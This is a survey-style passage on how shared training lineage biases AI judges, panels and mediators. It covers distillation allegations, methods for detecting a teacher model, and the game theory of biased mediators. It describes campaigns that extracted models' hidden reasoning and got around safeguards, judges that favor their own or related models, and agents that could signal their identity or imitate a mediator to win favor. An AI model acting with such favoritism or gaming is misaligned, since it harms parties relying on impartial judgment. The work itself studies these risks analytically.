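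Wang and colleagues base their conclusion that checking within a family is not enough on a comparison that isn't quite fair. Their same-family test had Qwen2.5-72B check the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, so the checked answers came from a weaker model than in the other tests. They did not test another Qwen model as a checker for Qwen2.5-72B.

The cues also differ from preference leakage because they appear in the prompt, and a checker can notice them in the first judge's reasoning. A student's inherited style leaves no such sign, and the first judge may honestly say it chose the answer for its depth or clarity. A checker that learned from the same teacher might find this explanation convincing. The method for choosing a checker could still be useful, since it relies on measured performance instead of model family. Applying it to leakage would require labeled comparisons that include students of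 the first judge.

### Panels and correlated errors

A panel of judges seems like a natural way to dilute one judge's bias, but it helps less when the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose k judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of φ between pairs. The variance of their average error is 1 + (k − 1)φ times what it would be if they were independent. The panel therefore provides as much information as

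n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent judges.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 2.6.

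The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On a second dataset, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points, but an evaluator would need labeled examples to identify that judge. Methods that weighted votes by each judge's estimated reliability closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting across four datasets.

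Choosing judges from different families did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. The average correlation was only 0.05 higher within families than between them, and the three most correlated pairs, led by Claude and Gemini, were all from different families. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel's effective size fell to 1.9. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.46. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the pattern also appeared on pairs of answers with more definite labels.

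Newer models have the same problem. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were right 91% to 93% of the time on 400 pairs of answers. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were worth about 1.4 independent ones. Adding eight other models, five of them small open ones, raised that number to 3.8 but lowered the majority's accuracy from 93.3% to 91.5%. Choosing a panel therefore means weighing the independence of its judges against their accuracy.

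These studies measure shared mistakes, not favor toward a particular student. A panel whose members' mistakes have a low average correlation can still favor one student if enough members are biased toward it.

Suppose a student model and its rival give equally good answers, and three of the five judges learned from the same teacher as the student. On 20% of the questions, the student's answer has a feature that these three related judges reward, so they all vote for it. On the other questions, each judge is equally likely to choose either answer, independently of the other judges. Each related judge then votes for the student 60% of the time, and each unrelated judge does so 50% of the time.

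The panel also chooses the student 60% of the time. Whenever the shared feature appears, the three related judges form a majority, so the two unrelated judges can't change the result. The panel would choose the student 57.5% of the time with only two related judges and 53.8% of the time with one.

The formula barely reflects this. The votes of any two related judges have a correlation of 0.17, and those of every other pair are uncorrelated. The average correlation across the ten pairs is 0.05, so the panel appears to be worth 4.2 independent judges.

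An evaluator who knows the lineage can reduce the tilt. Reporting each answer's share of the votes instead of the majority verdict would lower the student's result from 60% to 56%. Giving the three related judges one joint vote would lower it to 55%. Excluding them would remove the tilt, but the two remaining judges would often tie. An evaluator who doesn't know the lineage might see five different brand names and assume that the panel was balanced.

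Hossain and colleagues studied a similar case, where a group of judges on their ten-member panel fails together. They took the five judges most influenced by answer order and reversed the correct labels on pairs where many of these judges supported the losing answer. The reversals made the majority less reliable, yet with 20% of the labels reversed, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the panel's apparent effective size rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

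They then ranked the panel's verdicts by how many judges outside the vulnerable group supported them, and kept only the best-supported ones. These were correct 2.3 to 4.9 percentage points more often than the same number of verdicts chosen by overall support. The method doesn't require knowing why the judges fail together, so it could in principle work for judges with an undisclosed common teacher. The evaluator would still need a way to identify the group, such as trusted labels that include the teacher's students. The method performed slightly worse than ordinary voting when there was no such group, so using it as a precaution can make the results slightly worse.

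## How much lineage rival developers' models share

Many of the remedies above work only if the evaluator knows which models taught the candidate. Developers disclose this for some open models but rarely for commercial ones. Most public information about links between rival companies' models comes from accusations that American companies and officials made against Chinese developers in 2026. Researchers have also developed tests for traces of a teacher model in its student.

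### Documented students

The developers of the first well-known student models openly named the teacher models. In 2023, Stanford researchers made Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on an OpenAI model's answers, and another academic group trained Vicuna on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared.

More recently, many developers have used DeepSeek's R1 as a teacher. R1 is an open-weight model that writes out a long series of reasoning steps before its final answer. DeepSeek itself trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) lists similar projects at Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Tencent and Alibaba, in which developers paired difficult problems with solutions by teacher models.

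Some student models derive from several known models. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, describe X-Coder, a programming model that started from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. It was trained on prompts from OpenAI's o3-mini and solutions from several reasoning models, including R1 and a larger Qwen model.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, defines distillation as authorized if it takes place within one company or if an open model's license permits it. Authorization doesn't affect preference leakage, since a student model can pick up the same habits with or without permission.

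Even when a model is known to have been distilled from a teacher, only part of its writing comes from that teacher. Liu and colleagues took sentences written by distilled models and compared the probabilities that three models assigned to each one: the teacher, the student before distillation, and the distilled student. If the teacher gave a sentence a much higher probability than the original student did, they attributed it to the teacher. If those two gave it about the same probability but the distilled student gave it a higher one, they concluded that training had strengthened an existing tendency. These two types made up more than 70% of the sentences on average, and the teacher's share was highest early in a response. The method needs probabilities from both the teacher and the original student, so outsiders can't use it when the teacher is a closed model such as Claude.

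### What American companies and agencies allege

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It based the accusation on internet addresses, request metadata and other technical records, and in some cases on information from other companies. Anthropic reported that it traced some of the accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives, according to Just Security, a law and policy website.

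Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) extends the accusations to seven Chinese developers. The table gives Anthropic's minimum counts of exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | February report | September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
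| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | – |
| SenseTime | – | No count | – |

These counts are a poor guide to how much a model learned from Claude. Alibaba allegedly also used Claude to build its research infrastructure, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. The counts also leave out some training data. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, so it could train on Claude's text without sending those requests itself.

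Some of the alleged training used Claude's judgments. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, and in September that Zhipu and Xiaomi had also used Claude as a judge. In one Zhipu project, another American company's model solved security problems and Claude graded its solutions. A model trained on the results could pick up the other company's writing habits along with Claude's grading standards.

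Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. If so, a researcher who tested Moonshot's model, Kimi, through the company's service could have received text that Claude wrote. A Claude judge that favored this text would be showing self-preference, but the researcher might mistake it for preference leakage. Researchers can avoid this problem by running an open model's published weights themselves.

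On July 22, 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to make Kimi K3. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names six Chinese companies and lists the models that each allegedly used. The list for Moonshot includes versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

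OpenAI followed on September 30 with an account of a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked the model to write it out in another, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and stopped the campaign on July 28. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot.

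The latest allegations, from late October, are that DeepSeek and Moonshot used GPT-6 Astra to train newer models after Anthropic tightened its safeguards. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) notes that these reports rely largely on anonymous sources and that no public technical evidence confirms them.

### Replies and gaps in the evidence

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, pointed out to Kratsios that Fable 5 became public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15. He sarcastically concluded that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Other AI experts called the accusations political or reckless, noted the lack of evidence, and argued that model outputs are not copyrighted.

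Xian's objection makes it unlikely that K3 depended on Fable from the start, but it doesn't rule out a short round of fine-tuning on Fable's answers before launch, or earlier training on older Claude models.

The Chinese government has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes skepticism about the February accusations from critics who noted that Anthropic had itself been accused of overreaching when it collected data, including in a case over scraping content from Reddit. That criticism concerns Anthropic's consistency and has no bearing on whether the accusations are true.

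The accusations are that a company collected another model's outputs and that a particular released model learned from them. The provider of those outputs can check its own logs for evidence of collection. It is harder for the provider to observe whether the released model learned from the outputs, and only this matters for preference leakage. Anthropic states that Claude's reasoning helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but has not published evidence that would let outsiders check this. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for blaming Moonshot and cited security reasons for withholding more information.

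Some of the published details also conflict. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that DeepSeek gathered data for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of its sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in August and September 2025. Later versions of V3 could have been trained on those models' outputs, but the original R1 could not, because it came out in January 2025. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI released that model under a license that permits distillation.

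The evidence about K3 is mixed too. The agencies write that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of Fable 5 data. But Anthropic reports that Moonshot passed customer requests mostly to Opus, an older line of Claude models, and the only attempt to distill Fable that Anthropic describes was Zhipu's. Anthropic may have given the government unpublished information. The OpenAI campaign peaked after K3's launch, so most of that traffic could only have influenced later models.

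Some evidence comes from outside the accusing companies. The Stack's *Stolen valor* reports that eight researchers from seven institutions showed how to recover hidden reasoning from American models, and that their paper implicated Kimi and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

The accounts make it likely that several Chinese developers collected large amounts of text from American models. They give much less evidence of how strongly that text influenced any particular model. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the accused companies collected. The collected text could therefore have had a significant effect, but that also depends on how developers filtered it and combined it with other sources.

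### Tracing a teacher through grammar

A student's text may reveal its teacher. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Who Taught You That?*, using GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as the student. They trained each copy of GPT-2 on outputs from one of five open models in the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They then tried to identify each copy's teacher from its summaries, answers to questions and responses to instructions. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

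Comparing the wording of the student's and candidate teachers' texts did not reliably identify the teacher. Neither did choosing the candidate for which the student's text was most predictable (lowest perplexity). Gemma, for example, assigned high perplexity to its own student's summaries of film reviews.

Familiarity can explain why a judge favors its student only if the judge's perplexity on the student's text is low compared with a suitable baseline. Some models assign higher perplexity to most text than others do, so an unrelated model may assign the student's text a lower perplexity than the judge does.

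Grammar was more informative. Wadhwa and colleagues labeled each word with its part of speech and looked for common sequences of four labels, which they call templates. For example, "the final scene of" and "a strange story about" both fit the template "article, adjective, noun, preposition." They took the 50 most common templates in the teachers' texts, trained a simple classifier to predict the teacher from the templates in a text, and then applied it to the students' texts.

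The classifier identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset. It outperformed a classifier based on short word sequences on six of the seven datasets, and its average across all seven was about six percentage points higher. For three datasets, the paper's text gives figures two to eight points lower than its results table, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

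Even in the best result, more than a quarter of the identifications were wrong, though the conditions were favorable. The true teacher was always among the five candidates, and each student had only one teacher. Wadhwa and colleagues expect the signal to be weaker with further training, several teachers, or teachers trained on the same data.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Rawat and colleagues, whose paper appeared in July 2026, measure how a model has changed instead of examining only its final version. They take answers from each candidate teacher T and compute

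score(T) = L_R(T) − L_S(T).

L_S(T) is the suspected student S's average loss per token on the teacher's answers, which equals the logarithm of the student's perplexity on those answers. L_R(T) is the same quantity for a reference model R, usually an earlier version of the student. A high score means the student predicts the teacher's answers much better than the reference model does.

Suppose the student's loss is 0.9 on teacher A's answers and 0.6 on teacher B's, while the earlier version's losses were 1.3 and 0.7. The scores are the drops in loss, 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B, which point to A. The student's loss on B's answers may be lower because those answers are easy to predict.

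To test this, the researchers trained 19 small students, each on roughly 1,000 answers from a Llama, Qwen or GPT-OSS teacher. The method identified the correct teacher out of four candidates for every student. Without the reference model, the same loss measure was right for 29% of the Llama students and none of the others. In one test, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

The method also picked R1 from ten candidate teachers for each of seven public models that, according to their developers, had learned from R1. But when the researchers removed R1's reasoning and kept only its final answers, the method was never right. Unusual instructions to the teacher also reduced accuracy, to 50% in one test. Showing the candidate teachers a few of the student's own answers first raised it to 75%.

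In these tests, the candidates always included the true teacher. Deciding whether a model has any teacher among the candidates is harder. To decide this, Rawat and colleagues measured the gap between the two highest scores and counted the model as distilled if the gap exceeded a threshold. They tested every student once with its true teacher among the candidates and once without it, so guessing would be right half the time.

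| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New student, familiar teachers | 82.9% |
| Students of a new teacher | 60.5% |
| Public R1 students, threshold set on the other R1 students | 92.9% |
| Public R1 students, threshold set on the researchers' own students | 53.6% |

The threshold worked well only for the teachers the researchers had used to set it. The strength of the signal varied greatly between teachers, and it was too weak to detect in six of the seven students of Llama, the only teacher that didn't write out its reasoning. With a new teacher, the test also wrongly matched 5 of the 19 students to another teacher when their true teacher was missing.

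### What the test finds in existing models

Rawat and colleagues also applied their method to models with undisclosed teachers. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, they used QwQ-32B-Preview as the reference, and R1 had the highest score by a clear margin. This is probably the strongest of their cases, because the two QwQ models are closely related and R1 was released between them, so it could have been the later model's teacher.

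For R1, the method ranked OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview near the top. A second test also suggested a link to o1, which uses characters outside the basic English set more often than other models. When the researchers replaced those characters with plain-text codes, the score changed by about 0.06 to 0.07 for students known to have learned from o1 and by 0.94 for R1. R1's larger change could reflect o1's influence, but it could also come from the reference model, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which was a much more distant relative of R1 than the references used for the known students. The score also changed by 0.04 for one control model with no expected link to o1.

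The GPT-OSS results show why a high score doesn't establish which model was trained on another's outputs. R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest, which taken literally suggests that OpenAI trained its open models on Chinese ones. But R1 and GPT-OSS may resemble each other because both were trained on outputs from o1. The researchers also had no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS to use as a reference, so they used GPT-2 XL, which is too old to be reliable. They describe all of these cases as preliminary. One of the paper's authors works at OpenAI, which helped fund the research.

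The current accusations would be hard to test in this way. An outsider could compare an open Kimi or Qwen model with an earlier version, but Claude and GPT hide their full reasoning, and the test failed on R1's students without the full reasoning. The alleged students also have many possible teachers. If the earlier version had already learned from the same teacher, subtracting that version's loss would remove part of the signal. Xiaomi allegedly had Claude rewrite conversations from Xiaomi's own models, and Rawat and colleagues don't know which model their method would identify when one teacher writes the training text and another rewrites it.

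A negative result would therefore mean little in these cases. A strong positive result for an open model with a close reference would be good evidence that the two models are related, but it might not show whether one is the other's teacher or its sibling. If the developer releases neither the suspected student's weights nor its token probabilities, outsiders can't run the test and have to rely on disclosures and weaker comparisons of text.

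### Why proof of distillation does not measure favor

Even knowing for certain which model taught a student doesn't tell us how much the teacher will favor that student as a judge. Li and colleagues trained all their students themselves, so they knew each one's teacher, yet the preference leakage scores on Arena-Hard ranged from −4.4% to 37.1%.

A test can also detect a teacher model from far less training text than researchers have linked to favoritism. Rawat and colleagues could identify a teacher after 32 examples, while the smallest amount Li and colleagues tested for favoritism was 3,000 examples, or 10% of the training set. A positive test could therefore reflect an influence too small to noticeably affect a judge's scores.

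The detection method could also miss real lineage. It relied heavily on the teacher's reasoning, so it might not detect that a student had learned its teacher's way of presenting final answers, which are usually all that a judge reads. The method also assumes that the student imitated the teacher's text, so it could miss a student that learned from Claude's verdicts.

Comparing judges is also a less reliable way to measure favor when a student has learned from several companies' models. Suppose a student was trained on outputs from Claude, GPT and Gemini, and each of them scores it five points too high. Comparing their scores would show no bias. If the agencies' list for Moonshot is accurate, this could happen with Kimi models, because their alleged teachers include the models that evaluators would normally check against one another.

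Lineage evidence still helps evaluators decide which judges to examine. To measure how much a judge favors a model, they need to compare its scores with human ratings, as the studies of family preference did. This comparison doesn't require proof of distillation, but without that proof evaluators couldn't tell whether any favoritism came from training or from a coincidental similarity in style.

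## What shared lineage means for a model that mediates between rival agents

Suppose two companies' agents disagree over who should pay for a late delivery, and the companies let a language model settle the dispute. If one agent was trained on that model's outputs, the evidence on grading suggests that the model may favor that agent. This is an inference, since no published experiment appears to have had a model mediate between agents while varying which of them was trained on its outputs.

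In everyday usage, a mediator only helps the parties agree, while an arbitrator decides for them. A model can play either role. The difference matters because an agent can reject a mediator's recommendation, and can often refuse mediation altogether.

### The nearest experiments

Most studies of model mediators do not examine lineage. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compared language models with novice human mediators in a dispute between a buyer and a seller, but the disputants were people. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), the disputants were also models, with one mediator and five rounds of bargaining by default. Its experiments tested whether the simulation was reliable and useful for studying mediation, and whether its automatic scores matched human judgments.

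*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on six models in games where each agent gains by exploiting the others. In its prisoner's dilemma, two cooperating agents get 2 each, two defecting agents get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. The agents could let a mediator with a published rule move for them. Suppose the rule is to cooperate if both agents delegate and to defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. An agent that expects the other to delegate then gets 2 by delegating and only 1 by defecting. Mediation and contracts produced the most cooperation of the four types of mechanism tested. A mediator like this reads no arguments, so an agent's writing style can't influence it. But the parties must write down in advance what should happen in every case, which is hard in a dispute about whether someone's work was good enough.

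Studies of debate come closer to mediation, because a judge reads what both sides wrote. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), a Gemma 2 model settled disagreements between two debaters. In one pairing, Gemma 2 debated Aya-23, so the judge was related to one side. The study left the effect of using a judge and debaters from the same family to future work.

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) kept the judge fixed and varied the debaters, on questions that have no consensus answer. The judge mostly kept its initial position, whichever models were debating. This is some evidence that who writes the arguments doesn't have a large effect. It also suggests that the mediator's student may have a different advantage, which is that it may already share the mediator's opinion, because values can pass from teacher to student through ordinary training data.

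Lineage can also bias a ruling when an arbiter is related to the model that wrote the disputed document. In *Conflicted Records* (2026), a GLM model argues that a record contains a stereotype, and a Mistral model defends the record. Models from three providers then rule on their claims, and the paper treats this variety as a guarantee of data integrity. However, one of the three is Llama 3.3 70B, and Llama 3.1 8B wrote the record. If the larger Llama favors the smaller one's text, the Mistral model benefits even though it is not related to any of the arbiters.

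*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from multi-turn conversations. Seven models handled complaints from a simulated customer in conversations that averaged about seven to ten turns. Four of these models then scored each conversation on how the agent treated the customer, how it ran the process and whether the remedy was appropriate. After adjusting for differences in how the judges used the scale, the researchers compared each judge's scores with the average of the other three.

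Every judge gave its largest bonus to its own model: 0.27 standard deviations for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.19 for Qwen3-32B, 0.15 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.09 for GPT-5. Llama was one of the weaker agents, but this explains little of its bonus. A judge that separates good work from bad less sharply will overrate any weak agent, yet the Llama judge gave only 0.04 and 0.06 to two others, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. The favoritism did not change the top of the ranking, since all four judges put GPT-5 first and DeepSeek second.

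These judges scored one agent at a time and had no known distillation link to the agents, so the result is evidence that self-preference survives several rounds of conversation, but not that preference leakage does.

### What carries over from grading

Mediation resembles grading when the mediator compares two texts by a partly subjective standard. Suppose both agents explain why their proposed discount is fair, and the mediator picks the more reasonable explanation. This is nearly the same task as judging two chat answers, and an agent that shares the mediator's style of explanation through common lineage could have an advantage.

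A mediator's taste matters less when facts and a contract can settle the dispute. If a contract sets a penalty of 2% for each day of delay and the goods arrive five days late, the penalty is 10%, however well either agent writes. Preference leakage was also weakest in mathematics, where answers are easiest to check. Taste can still matter if the contract excuses delays "beyond reasonable control," because the mediator has to decide what was reasonable.

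A shared mistake can matter even when the contract is clear. Suppose the contract counts working days, but the mediator and one agent both tend to count calendar days. The mediator may accept that agent's wrong total because it would have made the same error.

Several rounds of mediation could reduce or increase a bias. A mediator that asks for delivery records and invoices relies less on how the agents present their cases. But if it decides several issues, small advantages can add up. For example, an agent with a 55% chance of winning each of three independent issues has a 57.5% chance of winning at least two.

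Negotiating in rounds also lets the mediator write proposals, which could hurt an agent it has taught. A small judge trained on a large model's evaluations can learn to overrate that model's answers. An agent that learned from the mediator might likewise overestimate how reasonable the mediator's proposals are and accept a poor settlement too soon. Grading experiments can't reveal this because the student never responds to the judge.

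### Four ways the mediator and the agents can be related

When one agent was trained on the mediator's outputs, the closest evidence comes from the training experiments by Li and colleagues. They suggest that the mediator would favor that agent, its "student", when the dispute is a matter of judgment, but the size of the bias depends heavily on which model mediates. Gemini clearly favored its own students, while LLaMA sometimes rated its students lower than an unrelated judge did. A company choosing a mediator would therefore learn more from testing the particular model than from applying an average figure.

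If both agents were trained equally on the mediator's outputs, the mediator may be biased toward each by the same amount, and the biases would cancel when it compares them. But equal amounts of training text may not produce equal bias. Smaller student models usually showed somewhat more leakage, so the mediator could still favor one of two agents that were trained on the same answers but differ in size.

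The bonus also no longer cancels out when someone else joins the dispute. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports no detectable extra preference for a model's own text in data on "AI–AI bias," the tendency of models to favor text by models over text by people. If models mainly share a preference for model-written text, a mediator may treat two agents equally but put a person who writes without a model's help at a disadvantage against either.

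**The mediator learned from one side's model.** This could easily happen by accident if a neutral company trained a small, cheap mediator on a leading model's verdicts, then used it in disputes where that model represents one side. The closest evidence is the small judge that was trained on GPT-4's evaluations and often chose GPT-4's deliberately bad answers, though this is weaker than the evidence from the experiments with students. The result suggests that a mediator's independence depends on who supplied its training data as well as who owns it.

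A mediator unrelated to either agent may still lean toward the one that happens to resemble it. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. They also found that stronger models make increasingly similar mistakes, which suggests that a capable mediator might favor a capable agent for reasons other than the merits of its case.

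Ng and colleagues' figures show how shared lineage could affect a dispute between a GPT-5 agent and a Llama agent. The table gives how much more each judge favors the GPT-5 agent over the Llama agent than the other three judges do, in standard deviations.

| Judge | Relation to the two agents | Extra favor for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Neither | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | Neither | 0.11 |
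| GPT-5 | Same model as one | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Same model as the other | −0.49 |

The Llama judge is a poor choice, as expected. Among the others, DeepSeek favored GPT-5 more than GPT-5 itself did. Part of DeepSeek's 0.31 comes from including the Llama judge in the baseline, but DeepSeek also favored GPT-5 more than Qwen did, although neither has a known link to the two agents. Excluding related models would have removed the worst judge and also one of the more moderate ones. The figures measure only how far the judges disagree, so they don't show which judge was right.

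### Why hiding the agents' names isn't enough

Removing the agents' names before the mediator reads their statements helps if the mediator responds to the names. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had groups of 9 to 25 agents elect a leader or vote to exclude members. When the agents could see one another's model families, they formed factions, even if the family names were false or replaced by colors. The factions disappeared when the labels were removed. Labeled groups took about 30% more rounds to reach a decision, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

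Judges favored models trained on their outputs even though they could not reliably recognize those models, so preference leakage doesn't depend on knowing which model wrote a text. A mediator that rewards the habits it has passed on to an agent will also reward them in an anonymous statement.

*Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) found that models could identify another model's family fairly accurately from its responses, although they named the exact version at most 26% of the time. They were best at recognizing versions within their own lineage. An agent that expects to benefit from being recognized could make this easier by using a telltale greeting or format.

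Del Giudice and colleagues provide some evidence against a strong effect of style. Without labels, agents still found messages from their own family more predictable, by up to 0.07 natural-log units per character, which is a perplexity up to a quarter lower at about four characters per token. Yet their votes barely followed family lines, whether the group was choosing a leader or answering difficult science questions. However, none of these agents had to decide which of two rivals had argued better.

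Li and colleagues suggest using a separate classifier to estimate how closely a judge and a candidate are related. A mediation service could use one to flag disputes in which one agent's writing resembles the mediator's much more than the other's does. Automatically penalizing the resemblance would be risky, because an agent can write like the mediator without having learned from it, and may deserve to win either way.

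### How much bias an agent would accept

Agents may keep using a biased mediator even if they can refuse mediation. A simple example with invented numbers shows why.

Two agents dispute a payment of 1,000. A model will award the whole sum to one of them, free of charge. Either agent can insist on an impartial human arbitrator instead, which costs each side 50. An agent with an even case has a 50% chance of winning before the arbitrator, so it expects 500 − 50 = 450. If the model's bias lowers its chance by t percentage points, it expects 10 × (50 − t) from mediation. It should accept when

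10 × (50 − t) ≥ 450, or t ≤ 5.

The agent therefore accepts any bias of up to 5 points. At 5 points, it expects 450 either way, while its rival expects 550. The rival gets the entire benefit that the disfavored agent would have gained from avoiding arbitration.

More generally, the largest acceptable bias is the cost of the alternative divided by the value of the dispute. If arbitration cost 200 and the dispute was worth 1,000, the agent would accept a bias of up to 20 points. If arbitration cost 50 and the dispute was worth 10,000, the limit would be half a point. Being able to refuse the mediator therefore protects an agent least in small disputes with expensive alternatives, which are also the disputes that companies have most reason to hand over to a model.

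The calculation assumes that the agent knows the bias. If it believes the model is fair but the bias is 12 points, it expects 500 and gets 380 on average, 70 less than it would have received from arbitration. The agent would be slow to correct this belief from experience. It would need the results of about 780 evenly matched disputes to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point bias at the usual significance level. Real disputes are rarely evenly matched, and the agent can't be sure which ones were.

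A bias also has the most effect when the case is evenly balanced. Suppose it multiplies an agent's odds of winning by 0.82. The agent's chance of winning falls from 50% to 45% in an evenly balanced case, but only from 90% to 88% when its case is strong. An agent that tested the mediator only with clear-cut cases would miss most of this effect.

### Why agents may follow a biased recommendation

In a dispute over money, one side's gain is the other's loss. Rival agents also face problems in which both lose if they fail to agree, such as choosing a common data format. In problems like these, a biased mediator can be stable even when everyone knows about the bias.

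In a second example, each agent chooses format X or format Y. If both choose X, agent 1 gets a payoff of 2 and agent 2 gets 1. If both choose Y, the payoffs are reversed. If they choose differently, both get 0. A mediator recommends X to both with probability p and Y to both otherwise.

Game theorists analyze such recommendations with correlated equilibrium, a concept that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. The mediator draws a pair of actions from a probability distribution that both agents know, and tells each agent only its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither agent can gain by disobeying while the other obeys. Write q(a, b) for the probability of recommending a to agent 1 and b to agent 2, and u₁ for agent 1's payoff. For every action a that the mediator might recommend and every alternative a′, the definition requires

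Σ q(a, b) [u₁(a, b) − u₁(a′, b)] ≥ 0,

summed over agent 2's possible actions b, and the same condition for agent 2.

The format mediator meets this condition for every value of p. An agent told to choose X knows that the other has received the same advice. If it obeys, it gets 2 or 1, depending on which agent it is. If it switches to Y, the formats differ and it gets 0. The same reasoning applies to a recommendation of Y, so obeying is always best. The expected payoffs are

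agent 1: 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p,

agent 2: 1p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p.

A fair mediator sets p at one half and gives each agent 1.5. If a 5-point lean raises p to 0.55, agent 1 gets 1.55 and agent 2 gets 1.45. The total is always 3, so someone who monitors only whether the agents coordinate, or their combined payoff, won't notice the bias.

Agent 2 may also have reason to take part. Suppose that without a mediator, each agent chooses at random, with probabilities that make the other indifferent between the formats. Agent 1 then chooses X two thirds of the time, and agent 2 chooses it one third of the time. They match in 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of cases, and each gets an average of 2/3. If the mediator always recommends X, so that p = 1, agent 2 gets 1, so even total favoritism toward agent 1 leaves agent 2 better off than having no mediator. An agent's obedience and willingness to take part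 therefore don't show that a mediator is fair.

The result depends on what the agents would do without the mediator. If they could agree to toss a fair coin, each would get 1.5 on average, and agent 2 would have no reason to accept a p above one half. Competition from another mediator would have a similar effect. A biased mediator has the most power when it is the only practical way to coordinate.

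### The incentive to imitate the mediator

If a mediator favors agents that learned from it, a developer could gain an advantage by training its agent on the mediator's outputs. The developer would not need access to the mediator's weights or a secret arrangement with the mediator's owner.

Suppose two developers' agents meet in 1,000 disputes a year, each worth 1,000, and training on the mediator's outputs costs 10,000. If only one developer trains on them, its agent gains 5 percentage points, or 50,000 a year at the rival's expense. If both do, the advantages cancel. The table shows one developer's yearly gain or loss compared with neither developer training.

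| This developer | Rival doesn't train | Rival trains |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on the mediator | +40,000 | −10,000 |
| Doesn't train | 0 | −50,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by training its agent on the mediator's outputs, whatever its rival does, but if both train, both are 10,000 worse off than if neither had. When both train, the mediation is fairer between the two but puts newcomers, small developers and people without agents at a disadvantage.

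The threat of refusal limits how much a developer can gain from bias. In the payment example, a developer benefits from a bias of up to 5 points, but a well-informed rival would respond to a larger bias by going to arbitration. A developer would therefore want an advantage that is small or hard to detect.

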